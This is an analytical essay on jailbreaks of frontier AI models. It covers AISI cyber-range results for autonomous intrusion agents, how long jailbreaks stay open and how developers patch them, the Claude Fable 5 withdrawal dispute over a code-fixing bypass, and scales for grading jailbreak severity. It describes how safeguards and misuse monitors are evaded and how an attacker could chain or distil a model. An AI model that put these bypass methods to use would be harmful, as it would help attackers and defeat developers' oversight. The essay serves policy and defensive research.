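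With only ten runs each, the difference between three and six could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Both scores depend on AISI's token limit, since the models were still improving when they reached it.

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98.4 per cent of the time to finish six in ten. A jailbreak that added a 1 per cent chance of failure at each step would lower the completion rate from six in ten to a little over four in ten.

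The models' own competence has improved quickly. Zero Energy is a harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
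| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports the counts for the two Astra models in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and adds that an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent, but the change from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, is still far too large to be due to chance.

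A typical run was long but cheap. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to the fastest run.

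Both models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the test shows what an attacker could do with a jailbreak that held for the whole run. It did not measure how hard such a jailbreak would be to find. A configuration error also made the network easier to attack than AISI had intended, because it let the models reach internal systems from the start. Nobody was watching for them. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design of the range. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the agency's deputy technology chief wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI considers the result a minimum for what the models can do, since a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve it.

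Other tests suggest that models' competence remains a limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once, but succeeded on average only 59 per cent of the time in scenarios with several stages, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces these scenarios, explains that a model may do well on separate tasks and still fail to put them in sequence or recover from its own errors. Someone with a jailbreak that works for only one kind of task would have to sequence the tasks and correct the errors themselves.

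### Fast and slow feedback

An intruder can usually tell within seconds whether a model's answer was right, for example by trying a password on an account. GTG-1002 could therefore use a model that sometimes invented passwords. A capable agent can also check its own answers. On Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools when something failed.

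Laboratory work is slower than an intrusion. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues waited up to a day to learn whether they had assembled their DNA correctly, and some procedures took several days to show a result. They also had staff and equipment to test their samples. Someone working in secret might have neither, and a wrong answer could go unnoticed for weeks. The small losses of accuracy that a jailbreak can cause are therefore likely to matter more in a laboratory than in an intrusion.

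The model's developer is probably less likely to detect laboratory work than an intrusion. The novices in the trial sent 23 prompts a day, whereas GTG-1002 sent several requests a second. A novice can also save an answer and work from it for a week without using the model. An agent carrying out an intrusion stops as soon as it loses access to the model, so the jailbreak has to keep working, and the account has to stay open, through many calls in a row.

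Each failed guess an intruder makes on a real network may also raise an alarm, much as each refused prompt may alert the model's developer. AISI's older ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no people to respond. The success rates in these tests therefore leave out the penalty for trial and error, which a careful defender can make severe.

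### Harms that need one answer

Some harms require only one answer. If Marta can ask a hundred times without consequences, she has about a 95 per cent chance of getting one particular answer, and it doesn't matter that her jailbreak won't work on the next question.

An unknown flaw in widely used software is the clearest case of an attacker needing only a single answer from a model. The attacker can test the flaw at once and can often use existing tools for the rest of the intrusion. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware without planted flaws, where the model could have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one. It succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but on none in the most difficult category. Finding a flaw this way may take an agent many steps, so an attacker who needs only one answer may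 still need a jailbreak that holds for a long time.

An idea could also be enough, if it pointed an expert towards a weapon that nobody had considered. OpenAI invited two specialists in pandemic science to look for such ideas using a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. In the passage that Turner quotes, they concluded that the model was weak at this and struggled to combine known biology into new threats. The specialists deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, as a non-specialist might. A specialist who asked precise questions could get more from the same model.

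For a specialist who lacks only one detail, almost every step is in the row for steps that need no model, and n is 1. Such people are rare, but the trial with novices is no reason to worry less about them, because they already have what the novices lacked.

With an agent, an attacker may need only one request. On Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only an objective, and they worked out every step themselves. Counting the user's questions would give an n of 1 for an attack that took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours. Such an attack is as easy as getting one answer only if the safeguards check just the opening request. Safeguards that keep checking what the agent does have thousands of chances to interrupt it.

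An attacker could also use a jailbroken frontier model for a single difficult step and leave the others to cheaper models that do not refuse. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money.

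## Whether access lasts as long as the project

A laboratory project may need answers for weeks or months, which gives the developer time to act even against a universal jailbreak like Piet's.

OpenAI's defences against biological and chemical misuse depend on whether an attacker's access lasts as long as the project. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company worries less about one answer slipping past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would probably need repeated help with specific problems over many steps. OpenAI is more cautious in cybersecurity, where it also tracks jailbreaks that work for only one task if that task could be an important step in a severe attack.

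### After a jailbreak works

| Response | What triggers it | How fast it acts | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing past conversations | Signs of risk that build up on an account | After the answers have gone out | Nothing yet, but the other responses can follow |
| Restricting the account | Repeated attempts at prohibited work, or signs of malicious intent | From the first request after the decision | Help with many borderline questions |
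| Suspending or banning the account | The most worrying cases | During a ten-day investigation, for the espionage group GTG-1002 | The account and any work in progress on it |
| Retraining the classifiers | A jailbreak that the developer finds or somebody reports | OpenAI's card gives no times | The method, on every account |
| Withdrawing the model | A risk that the developer or a government finds unacceptable | Within days of launch, for Claude Fable 5 | The model, as do all honest users |

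OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set level of risk in its monitoring to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. Signs of risk include repeated attempts to chain software exploits together or to get practical help with dangerous biology, so a single successful jailbreak could go unnoticed.

OpenAI can also make the model stricter for individual users. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more conservative refusal boundary, which it applies to accounts it considers high-risk. In cybersecurity, the model then refuses most of the dual-use requests it would normally accept. The monitoring system also uses more context for these users. An attacker who had been getting much of his help without a jailbreak could lose that help too.

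Linking one person's requests is harder when they arrive through another company's app. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that looks for models exceeding their instructions, and it acknowledges that some requests reach this monitor with nothing to connect them. The monitor can check each of these requests but cannot piece together the whole task or pause it. When OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data, it cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. OpenAI describes these limits only for this monitor, but a search for misuse across many conversations would presumably face the same difficulty.

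The records a developer keeps may not cover a whole project. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Fable 5, while the laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks. A reviewer with only the last 30 days of a similar project would miss almost half of it.

An attacker whose account is banned still has the answers they saved. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* relays a Wall Street Journal report about ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI's safeguards blocked most of the requests, but some users got step-by-step answers that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts after it identified the misuse. Late detection is even less useful against experts, who may need only a few answers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic said in September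 2026 that it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

An attacker who saves enough of a model's answers might no longer need the original model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that somebody could train another model on a frontier model's outputs and run it without comparable safeguards. This probably takes a large, organised effort, and OpenAI investigates coordinated attempts. But if one succeeds, banning the accounts afterwards does little, because the attacker already has the new model.

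Withdrawing a model cuts off honest customers along with any attackers, which gives developers a strong reason to try everything else first. AI Frontiers recounts that Fable 5 was already in use when the US government had access to it shut down over an alleged narrow jailbreak. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Holding a model back is much easier than withdrawing it, but takes away nothing that attackers already have.

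### How long a jailbreak stays open

Retraining the classifiers can make a jailbreak useless to everyone who has it, as Anthropic's update for Fable 5 did. *Rapid Response* (2024), an early paper on retraining defences from a few examples of a new jailbreak, explains that this reduces misuse only if the developer notices the jailbreak and updates the system before attackers can exploit it, and if a single failure does not do much harm. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". AI Frontiers disputes this because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

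Outsiders have few ways to settle the argument. OpenAI's card mentions a rapid-remediation process and a rapid response team, but not how long either takes to fix anything. AI Frontiers criticizes non-disclosure agreements for hiding developers' response times from the public and policymakers. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and its head reports that the developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and do not guarantee a fix.

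The evidence is better on whether old jailbreaks work on new models. OpenAI tested this with attacks that AI models had written to get past earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3 per cent of the attacks in the most severe biological category, while GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, refused 98.2 per cent. In cybersecurity, the share refused rose from 59.0 to 91.5 per cent. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise that model's attacks.

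A jailbreak of this kind that worked in July would probably have failed on the new model in September, though its user could have kept using the old model for as long as OpenAI offered it. The test left out the classifiers, so it does not show which of these attacks would have worked on the public service. OpenAI retried earlier cyber jailbreaks and variations of them on Astra with the full safeguards on, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. But new searches found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then had to fix.

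A long conversation gives an attacker more chances, and OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adjust their strategy to the model's replies. It counts the model as safe only if no attempt in a series gets harmful help. This measure is demanding because a model that resisted 99 per cent of independent attempts would resist 100 in a row only 37 per cent of the time. Astra did better than earlier models, although this test, too, covered only the model itself.

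A newer model can also be easier to jailbreak. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after noticing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". He says this partly solved the problem. An attacker who had kept an old method might therefore have had some reason to try it again. But the same release was much less vulnerable to attacks that extract a model's hidden reasoning. In an internal test, these attacks succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 11 weeks later.

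### Jailbreaks that developers never hear about

A developer can only patch a jailbreak it knows about, and many people who find one have no good way to report it. According to AI Frontiers, in August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both relied on bounty programmes with non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic also had an open but unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they had.

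Rich Barton-Cooper and his co-author on the essay tried Google's alternative, the feedback buttons in its product. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but cannot describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The essay does not say whether SpaceXAI fixed the problem, but FAR.AI still found dozens of universal jailbreaks when it tested the company's Grok 4.5 the following summer.

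Even a successful report may help only one developer. The agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Some researchers publish their findings on social media instead, which may force a quick fix but makes the jailbreak available to everyone until it is fixed. Others may stay silent, since looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies. AI Frontiers also suggests that developers may have a legal motive to ignore reports, because a record of known risks could help someone sue them.

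The essay proposes an independent clearing house that would notify every affected developer, allow a limited time for fixes and publish how long the fixes took. Software security has had a similar body since 1988. Researchers in that field traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months while the company repaired it. If an attacker already had a jailbreak, that would be a long time to leave it open.

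Better reporting channels would do little about jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Members of a terrorist group, for example, are unlikely to apply for a bounty, and AI Frontiers cites reports that Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

### A safety case built on lost time

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues put the time attackers lose to safeguards into a formula for risk. The developer in their example is hypothetical, as are its practices, such as updating the model and classifiers every 24 hours. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, each of whom needs at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. The risk per year is

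a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards change only p(t). With the unguarded model, a novice who makes Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. With the safeguards on, the same novice reaches the same chance of success only after

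r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for those r requests.

To estimate E(r), the developer gives red-teamers a list of harmful requests and records how many they get answered and how many hours it takes. When it would have banned a red-teamer, it tells them so and lets them continue, but adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. If it were ten hours, Marta, who lost six or seven accounts on average in the earlier calculation, would lose another 60 to 70 hours.

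Suppose Piet needs 60 answers and can use three a day, so the project would take him 20 days with an unguarded model. The developer patches each jailbreak a fixed time after Piet first uses it, and Piet then has to find another. The table uses the search times that Cunningham and colleagues reported, 27 hours for the older classifiers and 100 hours for the exchange classifier.

| Time until the patch | Jailbreaks Piet needs | Search time at 27 hours each | Search time at 100 hours each |
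|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 540 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 7 days | 3 | 81 hours | 300 hours |
| 30 days | 1 | 27 hours | 100 hours |

If each search takes 27 hours, daily patches add about 68 eight-hour days to Piet's project, so it takes 88 days instead of 20. Monthly patches would add less than four days. In this example, patching daily instead of monthly adds far more search time than making each jailbreak nearly four times as hard to find. If five novices a year would persist for 20 days but only one of them for 88, these safeguards would keep the other four from reaching the end of the project.

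The developer also prepares in case its safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that appears after the model has been in use for many months and cannot be patched. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, because novices need a long time to turn answers into harm. The developer has promised to correct any such problem within one month, restricting access to the model if necessary, so it would act in time. The three-month figure depends on the example's parameters, and the researchers describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

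### Where the safety case is weak

Daily patches are so effective in this example because Piet can use only three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues build the same limit into their test, where the developer patches after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. Without that limit, a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the whole list answered in one afternoon. A real attacker could do that too, at least for the questions he can foresee. If Piet asked 50 of his 60 questions on the first day and the other ten came up on ten later days, he would need 11 jailbreaks instead of 20. The argument is strongest for projects with many unpredictable problems, which fits laboratory work fairly well.

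Secret jailbreaks also weaken the argument, because the developer cannot patch a method that its classifiers miss and nobody reports. An attacker with such a method needs only one jailbreak for the whole project, however often the developer updates its classifiers (bottom row of the table). The developer can still estimate how long the method took to find without knowing what it is, as long as its red-teamers are at least as good at searching as the attacker.

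The hypothetical developer tries to reduce this problem by paying bounties and by buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak is already more than the hypothetical novice could spend. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak to many buyers, and may not want to deal with the developer.

The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that spreads publicly, since easy access could tempt people who would not otherwise try. With twice as many attempts, the risk would cross the developer's limit sooner than in the example.

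Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm, or when the harm comes quickly. Both could happen in cybersecurity. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4-hour median run on Zero Energy would fit between two daily patches. A developer would have to stop such an attack while the agent was still working.

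## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the scales for grading jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government forced a model to be withdrawn over a jailbreak that the model's developer considered minor. The two sides had no common way to measure its severity. Anthropic, and later the Frontier Model Forum, proposed scales for grading jailbreaks. Breadth is only one of the four factors in these scales.

### From release to redeployment

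Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's ordinary users. Anthropic doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic says testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

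Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models with immediate effect, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 that evening.

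The order also kept Mythos 5 from its vetted customers for two weeks, although Anthropic had given them the model to defend against attacks. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method in the Amazon report. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

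### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the concern as being that people could jailbreak a frontier model into helping with cyber-attacks. There were good reasons to take this seriously. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* recounts that Anthropic had described Fable's abilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, which in April it had considered too good at finding flaws for general release. Three days after Fable's launch, officials knew that somebody had got past its safeguards, but they could not tell from a demonstration on simple flaws how much further the same method would go.

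Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. The company argued that if such a finding justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no developer could release anything new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could match Fable 5's results in the report. Many found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could write it too, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Since anyone can download Kimi K2.7, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop an attacker who wanted those results.

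Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic gave her, and says Anthropic is not paying her. In the account Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and argues that a developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. The new classifier partly supports her argument, because Anthropic acknowledges it flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

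A script that tests a repair has to trigger the flaw, so a defender can use the same code as a test and an attacker can use it as a starting point. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* calls the code an exploit, while Anthropic calls it a demonstration and describes the whole technique as routine defensive work. But Anthropic also lists exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so "routine defensive work" describes the search for flaws better than it describes the exploit.

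Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also covers only the flaws in the report. A better test of the danger would be to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

Anthropic also had a strong interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor, since both models were offline until the government was satisfied. It ran the comparison itself and chose to show the report to Moussouris. Her agreement is still some evidence, because she is an unpaid specialist who described what the researchers did in enough detail for others to judge it.

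Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, so someone could accept it and still worry about this bypass. Resilient Cyber adds that CAISI verified Anthropic's figure for the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic's own post does not claim that CAISI verified the figure.

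When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The change therefore probably hindered attackers very little for the behaviour in the report. The change would matter more if the technique also worked on harder flaws, which Opus 4.8 might miss.

The government could not realistically require perfect safeguards before lifting the order. Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. As described there, the proof does not address how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much they unlock. The government could reasonably have set limits on both, but it had no agreed way to measure either. An unnamed source told Axios, in a passage Willison quotes, that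 resolving the dispute might only require a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

### Minor, narrow and universal

Anthropic's own distinction starts from what its classifiers are for. It sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- *Prohibited* requests help attackers far more than defenders, such as help with ransomware or with sabotaging a power grid.
- *High-risk dual-use* requests are normal in professional security testing but would also serve an intruder. Exploit development belongs here.
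- *Low-risk dual-use* requests mostly help defenders. They include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- *Benign* requests include debugging and installing patches.

The classifiers should block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block a large share of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin.

Under this system, a *minor jailbreak* gets answers within the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous requests, but does not reach the core harmful behaviour. A *narrow harmful jailbreak* unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity because attackers can do little with them. A *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. On 30 June, Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. FAR.AI's test in July found no universal jailbreak, which is independent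 evidence that Fable 5 had no cheap one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000.

The three labels depend on both how harmful the answers are and how many requests the method unlocks. A method that unlocked everything in the safety margin and nothing else would be broad, but Anthropic would presumably still call it minor.

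Whether a jailbreak counts as minor or harmful also depends on other companies' models. Anthropic treats finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models cannot easily find it, and as low-risk otherwise. A competitor's new release could therefore turn a narrow harmful jailbreak into a minor one, even if Fable 5 stayed the same.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which scores these qualities separately. Two of its four factors describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker:

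- *Capability gain* is the jailbreak's uplift, measured against the tools already available. The highest score, 4, requires output at the level of an expert or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.

The other two describe how soon it could cause real harm:

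- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores higher than one that needs many retries.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps secret, gets 0.

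The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

Anthropic can raise the level given by the sum but cannot lower it. It might raise the level because a single output is severe, because no quick fix exists, or because the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that have not been fixed. The last reason matters when an attacker collects narrow jailbreaks, since each could score low on its own.

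*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests were right, weaker models could already do everything the technique in the Amazon report unlocked, so it would also rate CJS-0 under these rules. That may be sensible, but Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and made its own main defence the condition that can end the scoring. Officials might also have worried about something the scale leaves out. A bypass that is useless to attackers can still reveal a weakness in the safeguards that someone could use to do more harm.

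### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of its own framework for cyber jailbreaks. Kumari reports that the Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

It has nearly the same four factors as Anthropic's scale, each scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains what a 0 and a 3 mean for each factor.

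| Factor | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable in cyber-attacks as the unguarded model |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without a redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by an expert | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
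| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope determine a jailbreak's severity, and the other two factors determine its likelihood. Their sum determines a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new cannot rate highly just because it is easy to use. For example, getting a model to help flood a website with traffic gains an attacker little, because black-market services already do it. The Forum stresses that developers should still use their ordinary policies and security ratings to deal with a jailbreak that scores 0.

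The Forum's top score for scope requires much less than most definitions of a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI requires a universal jailbreak to work on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. A jailbreak that only gets a model to find software flaws and write malware could get the Forum's full 3 points. The scope score therefore cannot distinguish a jailbreak with two uses from one that unlocks nearly everything.

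### One narrow and one universal jailbreak

One hypothetical jailbreak of a frontier model is narrow and makes the model find a single rare type of flaw in widely used software, which no other tool can find. A security team took months to discover the jailbreak and keeps it secret, and it works only after many retries with expert guidance. A second hypothetical jailbreak of the same model is universal. It is a version of Piet's block of text for cyber requests, posted on a public forum. Even a novice can use it, and the model then works about as well as it would without safeguards.

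The scores below are illustrative, and another assessor could reasonably choose different ones.

| | Narrow, Anthropic's scale | Narrow, Forum's framework | Universal, Anthropic's scale | Universal, Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Breadth or scope | Low | 0 | Highest | 3 |
| Ease of use | Low | 0 | Highest | 3 |
| Ease of finding | 0 | 0 | Highest | 3 |
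| Result | Probably low or medium at first | 3 of 12 points | CJS-4 | 12 of 12 points |

The narrow jailbreak can still receive a severe grade. If it revealed a critical flaw in software that most banks run, Anthropic could raise the level because of that one output, up to CJS-4 if it judged the danger great enough. Under the Forum's framework, the floor set by capability gain may also lift the final rating above what three points would suggest.

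If Piet's public text worked for only one kind of malware, it would lose the 3 points for scope and keep the other 9. It would still outscore a universal jailbreak that was secret, hard to find and hard to use, which would get only 6.

This order makes sense for a developer deciding what to patch first, since thousands of people could use the public text that evening. It is a poor guide to what a group such as GTG-1002 could do with its own universal jailbreak. The group would have experts to operate the jailbreak, and keeping it secret would delay a patch.

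Adding the scores also works poorly for long projects, because ease of use cannot make up for answers the jailbreak never provides. Anthropic recognises that a broader technique is more likely to cover all the steps of an attack, but a high score on another factor can still offset low breadth in the total.

### When open models catch up

If, six months later, a company publishes an open-weight model that finds the same rare type of flaw, the narrow jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, so its capability gain falls to 0 on both scales. Under Anthropic's rules it becomes CJS-0, even if it works as well as before. This could happen within months, based on AISI's estimate of how far open models lag on cyber tasks.

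The universal jailbreak's grade would fall more slowly. If the open model could do nine of every ten tasks that Piet's text unlocks, the text would still help with the tenth. A scorer would have to decide whether breadth means all the tasks the jailbreak unlocks or only those where it still adds something. Counting only the tasks where it adds something seems more consistent with the purpose of both scales. A universal jailbreak would then gradually become a narrow one as other models improved, even if the text and the guarded model stayed the same.

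A moving baseline is a reasonable way to measure uplift, but it makes grades hard to compare over time. If jailbreaks of a developer's models averaged CJS-3 one year and CJS-1 the next, its safeguards might have improved, or open models might have caught up.

The baseline can also make a developer's safeguards look better because a competitor's are worse. Tom's Hardware says that the Forum's comparison can include models with fewer safeguards. FAR.AI estimated that an attack on Grok 4.5 that unlocked the cyber domain cost as little as $24 to develop. If scorers count the help from that attack as already available, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-guarded model receives a low score. Each developer could then cite the others' weaknesses to treat its own as minor. The low score is accurate for an attacker choosing among models, but developers get little credit for fixing a weakness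 that other models still have.

### Who decides the score

Most of these scores depend on judgement. To score capability gain, an assessor has to know what every other available tool can do and how much the model's help would speed up an expert. For the narrow jailbreak above, one assessor might give the Forum's full 3 points because the model finds that type of flaw as well as it would without safeguards. Another might give 1 because the model still refuses everything else an intruder needs.

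Developers will often score jailbreaks of their own models, so the disputes over severity that AI Frontiers describes would probably continue under either scale. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level does not solve this problem, because the company also assigns the initial scores, and a 0 for capability gain alone makes a jailbreak informational.

Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software companies running their own system for rating flaws, and would prefer an independent body to own the scale. One candidate is OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so he also has an interest in the outcome, but the objection to developers grading themselves does not depend on his role there.

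He also draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic used as a model. CVSS has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Its scores describe how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or whether a particular organisation is exposed. Organisations that relied on the score alone often fixed the wrong flaws first. He reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases its deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS and instead uses a decision procedure that considers more context. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because a technique is much more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot.

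Anthropic considers whether attackers are already using a jailbreak when it decides how to respond, but neither scale scores this separately. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It promises to begin countermeasures against such a jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

Assessors can remove some of the judgement by counting things that are easier to measure. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks of any kind, including those outside cybersecurity, from 0 to 10 with the formula

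10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects to which the method can be adapted, and F the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a method affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80 per cent, which gives 6.95.

Suppose the two hypothetical jailbreaks each work on one of ten models, from one of five vendors, with perfect fidelity. The narrow one, which cannot be adapted to other subjects, scores 3.65. If Piet's text worked for every subject, it would score 6.65. These scores would not fall when open models caught up, because the formula has no term for uplift. For the same reason, a jailbreak that got tutorial-level advice from many models could score higher than one that got a model to find a critical unknown flaw.

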